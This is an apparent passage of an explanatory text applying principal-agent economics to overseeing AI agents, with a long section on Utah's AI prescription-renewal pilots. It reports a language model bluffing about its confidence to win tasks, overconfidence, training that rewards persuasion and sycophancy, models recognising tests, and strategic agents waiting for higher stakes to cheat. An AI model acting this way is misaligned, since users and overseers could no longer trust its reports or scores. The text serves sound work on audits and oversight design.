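The calculations so far assume that scoring an agent's work measures its error rate without changing it. But people often behave differently when they know they are being scored. They may work harder, pick easier tasks or concentrate on whatever the grader looks at. Economists study this as the relationship between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal can't see.

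Suppose the manufacturer hires a human consultant to write its supplier assessments. 90% of her recommendations are sound if she takes care, and 80% if she doesn't. A flat fee for a single month's work gives her no financial reason to take care. If the firm docks her fee for every unsound recommendation, she will lose money on about 10% of her recommendations even when she takes care. She will probably want higher pay for that risk.

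### Reviewing a block of work

A long relationship can remove most of this problem, as Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, shows. His "review strategy" judges the total over many tasks instead of each result:

1. For a block of R tasks, the principal pays the full fee whatever the results.
2. At the end of the block, the principal counts the successes. The agent passes with at least Râ − B of them, where â is the success rate that proper effort would produce and B is a margin for bad luck.
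3. If the agent passes, a new block begins. If she fails, the two sides spend M tasks on the worse terms they would have agreed for a one-off job, and then start a new block.

The table shows how this would work for the consultant with a short block and a long one.

| Tasks in the block | Sound recommendations needed | Chance that a careful consultant fails | Chance that a careless one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
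| 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 4% | 44% |
| 400 | 342 (85.5%) | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The longer block is less likely to fail a careful consultant and more likely to catch a careless one. When R rises from 40 to 400, the typical chance error in her total grows only with the square root of R, from 1.9 recommendations to 6. The firm can therefore raise the margin from 3 to 18, which covers much more bad luck even though it is a smaller share of the recommendations. Radner gets the same effect in general by making B proportional to R raised to a power between one half and one. The chance that a careful agent fails is at most Râ(1 − â)/B², which then shrinks towards zero as R grows.

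The consultant has to care about the future, though. The purchasing expert needs ten months to grade 400 recommendations, so a penalty won't deter a consultant who plans to retire before then. Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, some review strategy gives them nearly as much as they could get if the firm could see the consultant's effort. Neither side needs a binding contract. If the firm stops paying the full fee, the consultant stops making an effort, so the firm also has a reason to keep its side of the agreement.

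Radner also assumes that luck is independent from one task to the next. If the consultant learns in January that a steel shortage will make suppliers unusually hard to judge all year, she may expect to fail however hard she works, so the threat of failing would no longer motivate her.

Even when the assumptions hold, the pass mark weakens the consultant's incentive to try near the end of a block. She has little reason to keep trying once she has 342 sound recommendations, which guarantee a pass, or 59 unsound ones, which rule it out. Radner suggests paying a bonus for successes above the pass mark and making the penalty longer the further she falls short. The firm might also hide the running count from her. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (2025) finds that keeping performance signals private makes more outcomes possible, but that under fairly general conditions the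 gain is small when both sides are patient.

### Limiting how often an agent can make a claim

A principal may also depend on information that only the agent has. Suppose two plant managers disagree about which supplier to use for each of two parts. Each manager cares twice as much about one part as about the other, and the firm wants the manager who cares more about a part to choose its supplier. If the firm asks them how much they care, both will claim that every part is vital.

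*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this by limiting how often people can make each claim. Here, each manager must mark exactly one part as important. If they mark different parts, each gets his choice for the part he marked. If they mark the same one, the firm tosses a coin for each part.

Suppose getting his way is worth 2 to a manager on the part he cares about more and 1 on the other, and he thinks his colleague is equally likely to mark either part. If he marks honestly, he gets 2 when they mark different parts and an average of 1.5 when they mark the same one, averaging 1.75 overall. If he marks the wrong part, he gets 1 when they mark different parts and an average of 1.5 when they mark the same one, averaging 1.25 overall. He can no longer exaggerate everything, and swapping his two answers leaves him worse off.

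The limit sometimes forces people to lie. If a manager's interest in each part is equally likely to be strong or weak, both parts will matter equally to him half the time, and one of his two answers will then be false, so 25% of answers are false on average. With 100 parts and 50 "important" labels, the number he cares strongly about will usually be close to 50, and only about 4% of his answers need to be false. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of wrong decisions can be made to approach zero as the number of linked decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, had to loosen one of the original paper's bounds, but the main theorem still holds.

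The manufacturer could use the same idea on a consultant who warns about nearly every supplier so that nobody can blame her for a late delivery. If it knows that about 50 suppliers in 400 are risky, it can give her exactly 50 warnings, and she will want to use them on the riskiest suppliers. But this depends on the manufacturer knowing the right number and on the suppliers' risks being independent. If a recession makes 120 suppliers risky, the limit forces her to leave 70 of them without a warning. The limit also won't stop her from sparing a supplier that has bribed her and using the warning on an innocent one.

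### How reputations fail

Online marketplaces show how strongly a record can influence people and some of the ways they get around it. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers and found that when a seller first received negative feedback, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Later negative ratings did much less damage and arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

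In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain some of this with a model in which a seller who has lost her good reputation has less to protect, so she makes less effort. The bad reviews before an exit fit that explanation, since a seller who is about to leave doesn't need a reputation. But some sellers may have run into trouble that caused both the bad reviews and the exit.

A reputation protects customers only while its future value to the seller exceeds what she could gain by abusing it. A seller who delivers 200 phone cases and then keeps the money for a €5,000 camera still has a record of 99.5% successful sales. If the consultant makes a profit of €2,000 a month and a supplier offers her €100,000 for one favourable assessment, her reputation would have to be worth more than four years' profit to deter her from accepting. That one assessment would hardly change the firm's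 average error rate for her.

An agent can also build its record on easy work. Cabral and Hortacsu mention eBay users who gained favourable feedback by buying things instead of selling them. For AI agents, *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compares two hypothetical records, one with 500 debugging tasks, 92% of which passed automatic tests, and another with 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, 85% of which satisfied expert reviewers. A single score would probably favour the first agent for auditing a contract that controls $10 million, although it has barely any relevant experience. The paper proposes a separate record for each kind of work, including how strictly each result was checked. The proposal is conceptual and has no supporting data, but the manufacturer can already prevent much of this problem by assigning the tasks itself.

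Finally, an agent with a bad record may be able to start again under a new name. If this takes no money or effort, a bad record can never be worse than no record, because anyone who has one will drop it. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that people can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. This deters cheats from starting again, but honest newcomers are treated poorly too. A software vendor can rename an agent just as easily, so the manufacturer would have to check a new agent's work heavily even though most new agents aren't renamed old ones.

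### The Confidence Game

These problems become more complicated when an agent reports how likely it is to succeed and the user relies on that report to decide whether to hire it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user with a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works but costs more, or pay an AI agent to try. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees its results only on tasks she delegates.

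Suppose that a success is worth €100 to her, doing the task herself costs €40 and the agent charges €10. She should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. Say that 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 20% chance. She knows these figures but thinks it equally likely that the agent is honest or strategic, and she expects a strategic agent to report high confidence every time. (In the full model, she is also uncertain about its ability.) Bayes' rule then tells her how to revise her belief after each result:

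| What she sees | Probability if honest | Probability if strategic | New probability that the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, then success | 54% | 62% | 47% |
| High confidence, then failure | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| Low confidence, so no delegation | 40% | 0% | 100% |

At the start, a report of high confidence implies a 72.5% chance of success, so she delegates. After one success, the same report implies about a 72% chance on the next task, and she delegates again. After one failure, it implies only a 64% chance, and she stops. Even a success slightly lowers her belief that the agent is honest, because strategic agents report high confidence more often.

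A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff and collect the fee now, but it has an 80% chance of failing and losing the next fee. If it puts more than about 44% of the total weight on the present fee and the rest on the next one, it gains by bluffing on every hard task. A more patient agent would bluff on only some hard tasks.

Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty is never an equilibrium in the two-period version of their game. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. Their analysis excludes some equilibria that would be worse for both sides. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute any failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. Strategic agents would then bluff, because bluffing would have no downside.

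In the model, the more a user trusts an agent's honesty and ability, the more room the agent has to bluff. If the user in the example started out 90% sure that the agent was honest, she would still be 59% sure after a failure and would still delegate, so a strategic agent could bluff on every hard task. A firm could therefore be slower to notice when an agent with a long good record starts to exaggerate.

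An agent may also have a reason to understate its confidence, because a task it isn't given can't damage its record. Such understatement can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, and it always occurs alongside bluffing on some other tasks.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its chance was low and 98% of those where its chance was high. Where the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed less often, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to trust it.

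In another version, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy outside the game, and 19 points higher in the game. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14, so the estimates also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

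Arghal and colleagues use the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed couldn't recover it.

The experiment put the model in a game that rewarded it for being hired, so it doesn't show how often agents bluff in ordinary use. The user also has fewer options than a firm. She pays the fee whatever happens and never learns about the tasks she keeps. The manufacturer can score every forecast with a proper scoring rule and have its expert review some of the cases where the agent reported low confidence. That would help, but Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such rules can fail to produce honest reports when the forecaster has a stake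 in the decision. An agent has such a stake if it advises on which suppliers to assess and its vendor earns a fee for each assessment.

### When a good average is enough

How much this matters depends on the damage an agent can do before someone corrects it. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In that situation, the agent may do badly for a while when it meets a new kind of case, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

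Let D be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the agent makes before training can take account of a given one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that does what we want, to grow no faster than

D × k × √T

With four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it. He also assumes that the training rewards the right thing, which is a strong assumption when the work is hard to judge.

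For the manufacturer, k matters as much as D. Suppose a bad assessment of an ordinary supplier costs at most €5,000. If the firm learns only from deliveries, the agent writes 2,400 assessments before the first six-month outcomes arrive, and the losses could in theory reach €12 million. With expert verdicts and monthly corrections, the maximum falls to €2 million. Losses this large would require every assessment to be as bad as possible, which is very unlikely, but slow feedback can make work high-stakes even if each decision is small.

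A low error rate is not enough for suppliers that could stop the factory. Suppose one agent makes 20 unsound recommendations a month, each costing €5,000, while another makes one, which shuts the factory and costs €20 million. The second agent has an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, but its one error costs 200 times as much as the first agent's 20 combined. If the shutdown also drives away the firm's largest customer, retraining the agent won't bring the customer back.

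Christiano roughly divides the problem of making AI do what we want into low-stakes cases and "handling catastrophes". We can learn little about catastrophes from an average, just as we struggle to rule out rare failures by testing. A strategic agent makes this worse because it can choose when to fail, as the phone case seller does by cheating on the camera, which is worth the most.

Low-stakes decisions aren't always safe either. Christiano points out that AI could cause serious harm in a thousand small steps that people don't understand. For example, an agent might move a few more orders to the same supplier each month, giving a reasonable argument each time. The expert could approve all 40 recommendations she reads without noticing that the firm is becoming dependent on one company.

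### Whether an AI model cares about its record

Radner's consultant works carefully because she wants to keep earning her fee. An AI model earns no fee and may not care whether the firm uses it next month. Some models may act as if they care, as the one in the Confidence Game experiment did, but whether they do so outside a game depends on how the developer trained them. A firm shouldn't assume that the threat of losing work will make a model more careful.

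The developer cares about its agent's record because it loses revenue when customers leave. It can respond to a bad record by improving the model, but it can also tune the model for the tasks that customers score, or sell the same model under a new name. One manufacturer's business may also be too small for the developer to notice. If many customers shared their records, the developer would have a stronger reason to improve the model, but also to make it look good on whatever the records measure.

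Training can produce a similar effect even if the model has no goals. If the developer trains the model on expert verdicts, it will reinforce whatever experts approve, including things that merely impress them. Suppose that 80% of an agent's recommendations are sound, and the expert accepts all of those plus one in ten of the unsound ones, for a total of 82%. If training makes the agent write more persuasively and she now accepts four in ten of the unsound ones, her total rises to 88%, although the advice is no better. Arghal and colleagues cite studies which found that training on human feedback can lead to manipulation, deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The firm can guard against this by keeping some graders' verdicts out of training and comparing them with the rest.

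Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which could make their scores misleading if they behave differently when they recognise one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors in the study. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and doesn't show that they change their behaviour when they do. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

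### What random audits can and can't repair

Random audits of real work avoid much of this problem because the agent has no separate test to recognise and can't predict which assessments the expert will read. They also make it pointless to hide hard cases, as long as they include cases where the agent reported low confidence or declined to give advice.

For someone who cares about penalties, random audits can also deter cheating. If the firm audits a share q of the work and always recognises a dishonest assessment, cheating doesn't pay as long as

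q × penalty > gain from cheating

With a 10% audit rate, deterring a €100,000 bribe from a supplier takes a penalty of more than €1 million. Auditing half of the assessments for critical suppliers lowers this to €200,000. If the expert recognises only half of the dishonest assessments, both figures double. Few consultants could pay such penalties, and a language model can't pay anything, so for a model the audits mainly measure behaviour. The contract could make the vendor pay the penalty, since it has money and a reason to prevent a repeat.

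The audits are limited by the expert's judgment. If training has made an agent persuasive enough to fool her, choosing the assessments at random won't help, although delivery outcomes may eventually reveal the problem. She also needs to look at the firm's orders as a whole to notice a gradual shift towards one supplier.

Random audits are weakest against a single act that does irreversible harm. If an agent writes 399 honest assessments and one disastrous one, an audit of 40 has a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the expert may read it after the firm has signed the contract. For the few suppliers that could stop the factory, she has to read the assessment before the firm acts on it, however good the agent's record is.

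## Checking less as the record grows

For most other suppliers, the firm can let the record decide how much to check. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose the purchasing expert's four hours cost €400, she finds 80% of unsound recommendations, and acting on an unsound one costs the firm €20,000. Checking then pays if the error rate is above 400 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 2.5%. In her first sample, two of the 40 recommendations were unsound, an error rate of 5%. At that rate, a check saves €800 on average, twice what it costs.

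The threshold depends heavily on how much a mistake would cost. If a mistake about an ordinary supplier costs only €5,000, the threshold is 10%, and the firm could skip the check even with the agent's first record. If a mistake would shut the factory and cost €20 million, the threshold is one error in 40,000, and the expert could never confirm a rate that low.

A check that finds fewer errors is worth less, so the threshold rises to 4% if the expert finds only half of the errors. A cheap check can be worth running even if it misses most errors. An automated judge that costs €2 and finds 30% of errors is worth running whenever the error rate is above about 0.03%. The firm should also count false alarms as a cost. If the expert wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations and each rejection costs €1,000, the threshold rises to about 2.8%.

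If more assessments pass this test than the expert has time to read, she can start with those where a check saves the most, as long as she keeps some time for a random sample.

### Expected rate or upper bound

The error rate in the rule can be either the upper confidence bound or the expected rate, both calculated from the record. The upper confidence bound falls to 2.5% after 119 clean tasks in a row, which takes the expert three months. That assumes her grades are correct. If she misses one unsound recommendation in five, she needs 149 clean tasks. The expected rate falls below 2.5% after one clean month of 40 tasks. For an observer who began with no opinion about the agent, the chance that the next recommendation is unsound is then 1 in 42, or 2.4%.

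The expected error rate is the right one to use if the losses are modest and the firm makes the same choice many times. The average loss is proportional to the error rate, so an agent that is equally likely to have a rate of 0% or 4% causes the same average loss as one with a known rate of 2%. A firm that waits for the upper bound to fall far enough pays for two more months of checks that it expects to cost more than they save.

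But the 2.4% depends heavily on assuming that the observer started with no opinion. After 40 clean tasks, an error rate of 7% is still possible, and if the agent repeats one mistake across many suppliers, the losses will arrive together. A firm that couldn't survive those losses in a single month should use the 7% upper bound. The same applies when errors would harm someone other than the person who decides to check less, as when a regulator decides how closely physicians must watch a machine that renews prescriptions.

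### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has been making that decision since 2025. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can pause enforcement of some state rules against a company for a year while it collects data. One such agreement lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

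A patient proves her identity, photographs the label of her medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. The system compares this information with a national prescription database and recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title, reduces checking in three phases:

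| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which drew on Politico, described a stricter rule, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the system handled that class alone. The agreement counts 250 patients in total, and a legal commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also says the rule covers the first 250 patients. Doctronic may have planned to do more, but the agreement doesn't require it to count each class separately.

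The difference is large because the drug list has at least nine classes. A good record on allergy tablets and blood pressure pills is weak evidence about blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can do much more harm. If 15 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner and physicians agreed with all of those renewals, the true disagreement rate for that class could still be 18%.

### What a pass mark shows

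Doctronic's agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the system as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. A later agreement sets one for Legion Health, a company whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription goes out, and above 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

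Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6%. With nine in 1,000, that upper bound falls to about 1.6%. The table gives the chance that systems of different quality would pass each stage, assuming errors are independent.

| True agreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
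|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first stage isn't very selective. A system with 97% agreement passes about one time in eight, while one with 99% agreement fails about 11% of the time. The second stage is much better at stopping weak systems, but by then patients already have the drugs. A system with 97% agreement would reach its tenth disagreement, and fail, after about 333 requests on average. If physicians review those requests within days, few patients will have taken an unsuitable drug for long, but the second stage offers much less protection if the reviews come months later.

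Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026, including one in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla needs only 95% agreement to move to the next phase, but it can't miss a single "hard stop", a patient who should never get the drug without seeing a physician. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 100 patients in advance, the next 400 in weekly batches, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

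Five disagreements in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 10%. That rate would be alarming for blood thinners but may be reasonable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, since the decision rule allows more errors when each does less harm. Counting hard stops separately is also sensible, because a 95% agreement rate can hide a dangerous prescription. But the count is weak evidence if hard stops are rare. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the system catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

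### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9% of recommendations, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of all cases to a physician. Reviewers thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%.

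News coverage of the results gives percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients and was still under way two months later, so the data probably come from fewer patients. If there were 200 requests, physicians would have disagreed with about 13 of 144 recommended renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

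Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that calls the results "very reasonable", reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, compared with the 91% that the first physician approved. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information, and agreed with the system in about two thirds of them. This could only raise the figure, whereas a second review of the 91% might have led to objections to some of those renewals.

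The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and their employer benefits when they agree with its system. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, both physicians could approve the renewal without knowing anything was missing.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only about 91% of such cases, a system as good as a physician would almost certainly fail Legion's 98% test. Legion's narrower range of drugs may produce less disagreement. If it doesn't, the pass mark could reject good systems or encourage a company's reviewers to approve cases they would normally question.

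The slides also describe the disagreements as generally low-risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents. Doctronic supplied those ratings, using a published scale. The ratings are more informative than an agreement rate alone, because the decision rule depends on how much harm an error does as well as how often it happens. But serious errors are rare, and a few hundred cases are too few to estimate their rate.

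### The objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Patients who keep renewing without such a review may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

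The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They promised the system would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two, and kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

That is a good answer to the worry that patients were already in danger, but the letter doesn't define how many cases or what error rate would count as consistent safety. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to work independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses drugs, or serves some groups of patients worse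 than others.

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. In November 2026, HealthDay reported that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list, though the state's earlier slides mention only one.

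Utah has responded to some of the criticism. It started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, and Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new round of pilots includes outside evaluators. Nolla met with the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews. These changes address who evaluates the AI's work, which was probably the weakest part of Doctronic's early record.

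### How people relax their checks

Most people who use AI agents have no pass mark and check less as they get used to the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic (2026) studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code, who can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed automatically. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

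The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction) compared with 5% for new users. So they may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong, which can be a better use of their attention. The data don't show whether each user's experience justified the change. People whose agents made serious mistakes may also have stopped using the product, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

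Checking less is justified if the person's checks would have found the errors. Suppose a manager skims 100 of the agent's assessments and notices nothing wrong, but skimming finds only one in ten unsound recommendations. If 10% of the recommendations are unsound, he had a 37% chance of noticing none of them. An expert who finds 80% of errors would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding none in the same 100. If both found no errors, only the expert would have a good reason to check less.

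The new work also has to be of the same kind as the work in the record. A programmer who has watched an agent fix hundreds of small bugs has a reason to approve the next small fix without reading it. She has much less reason to let the agent change a live customer database, though the same approval setting may cover both. The studies of people's expectations described earlier suggest that many users will generalize too far from a good impression.

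Careful reviewers can become less careful over time. The American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, in which clinicians trust a system's recommendations too much. A reviewer who has approved 200 renewals in a row may read the next one less closely and find fewer errors, just as the agent's record starts to look excellent. The firm can test for this by adding some assessments with known mistakes to her pile. If she catches 18 of 20 in January but only 11 of 20 in June, the agent's record may look cleaner partly because she is missing more mistakes.

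### How quickly an audit notices a change

Once the agent's error rate is below the threshold, an individual check costs more than it saves. At an error rate of 1%, the expert's check costs €400 and saves €160. Forty random audits a month therefore have a net cost of €9,600, but they can reveal that the agent has become worse. If its error rate rose to 10%, the 360 unaudited recommendations would cost the firm an extra €648,000 a month. The audits would pay for themselves if, once every five years, they revealed such a rise a month sooner and the firm then stopped relying on the agent.

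An audit reveals a rise in the error rate sooner when it covers more items. Suppose a prescription system handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 5% of them, or 50. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance that a month's sample contains no errors is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the system handles only 200 renewals a month, physicians review just 10, and the chance of seeing no errors is about 60%. A small pilot should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

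But a single error doesn't prove that anything has changed. The next table compares three alarm rules, assuming 50 reviews a month and an error rate that rises from its normal 1% to 5%.

| Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of an alarm in the first month after the rise | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 1.4 months |
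| 3 | 1.4% | 46% | 2.2 months |

The rise adds 40 bad renewals a month. Waiting for three errors instead of two would let through about 30 more of them on average, but false alarms would come every six years instead of every 11 months. For blood thinners, a false alarm a year is probably worth accepting. The reviewers can also count errors over the latest 50 cases instead of by calendar month, so that an error at the end of one month and another at the start of the next count together.

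### When to restore full checking

A firm that relaxes its checks should decide in advance what will make it restore them. One trigger is a new version of the agent, since an earlier version produced part of the record. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary on the pilot appears in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, calls a related problem "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a tool substantially after an organisation has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

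Doctronic's pilot shows how easily this could happen. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found many of its refusals too cautious. Those refusals make up about 9% of all requests. If the system started approving them, about one approval in nine would be of a kind it had never approved before, and probably harder. The agreement also provides for regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and for training it on clinical outcomes. But its phases are based on the number of patients, so 250 reviews of an early version could help a later one move to phase two.

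A new task family is another trigger for closer checking. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list and hopes to add some later. The system's record on tablets is evidence that it can verify a patient's identity and find the right prescription, but not that it asks the right questions about an injection. Physicians would have to review the first injectable renewals before they went out, even if tablets had reached phase three by then.

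The third is a cluster of errors. Three unsound recommendations about Polish suppliers with the same kind of lease suggest one cause, so the firm can return to checking every such supplier and leave the others on random audits. It should also review similar recommendations it has already followed. If the three errors have nothing obvious in common, the firm is safer checking every recommendation until the expert knows more. With 400 assessments a month and one expert, this means the firm stops acting on recommendations she hasn't read.

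The old record can still count as related evidence after a small change, but the decision to reduce checking again should depend on the new verdicts. Otherwise, a long record could hide a recent decline. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks without error and then makes five errors in the next 50 has an overall error rate of about 0.5%, but a recent rate of 10%.

### Graduated authority

Checks can be reduced for some kinds of task before others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes graduated authority. An agent with little record works under tight limits and close oversight, and gains more freedom as it earns trust. The paper sets out a framework for handing tasks to people and AI agents, but doesn't report an experiment on whether graduated authority prevents losses.

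The decision rule gives one way to set the limits. If the expert's check costs €400 and finds 80% of errors, the firm can work out the largest loss that it should let the agent risk without a check:

largest loss = €400 / (0.8 × upper bound on the error rate)

| Clean tasks in a row | Upper bound | Largest loss without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | €6,900 |
| 119 | 2.5% | €20,000 |
| 299 | 1% | €50,000 |
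| 2,995 | 0.1% | €500,000 |

After one clean month, the agent could handle ordinary suppliers with only random audits, while the expert kept reading assessments where a mistake could cost more than a set limit. That limit would rise roughly in proportion to the number of clean tasks and fall after an error. In practice, a supplier that could stop the factory would stay above the limit.

These limits depend on the agent being as reliable on tasks where a mistake would cost a lot as on the tasks that built its record, where a mistake would cost little. Like the phone case seller with the camera, a strategic agent could behave well until its limit was high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Even an honest agent may do worse on large suppliers with complicated accounts. The firm should have the expert grade a batch of assessments at each new level before raising the limit to that level. It should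 also cap the total amount at risk in a month, because the same mistake could cost €20,000 on each of 50 suppliers.

Utah's pilots are the closest thing to a practical trial of this idea, since each phase gives the system more freedom than the last. But the Doctronic pilot has no comparison group of patients whose renewals continued to get full review. If Doctronic reached phase three without an incident, it would be hard to tell whether the phases had worked or the system had been safe enough from the start.
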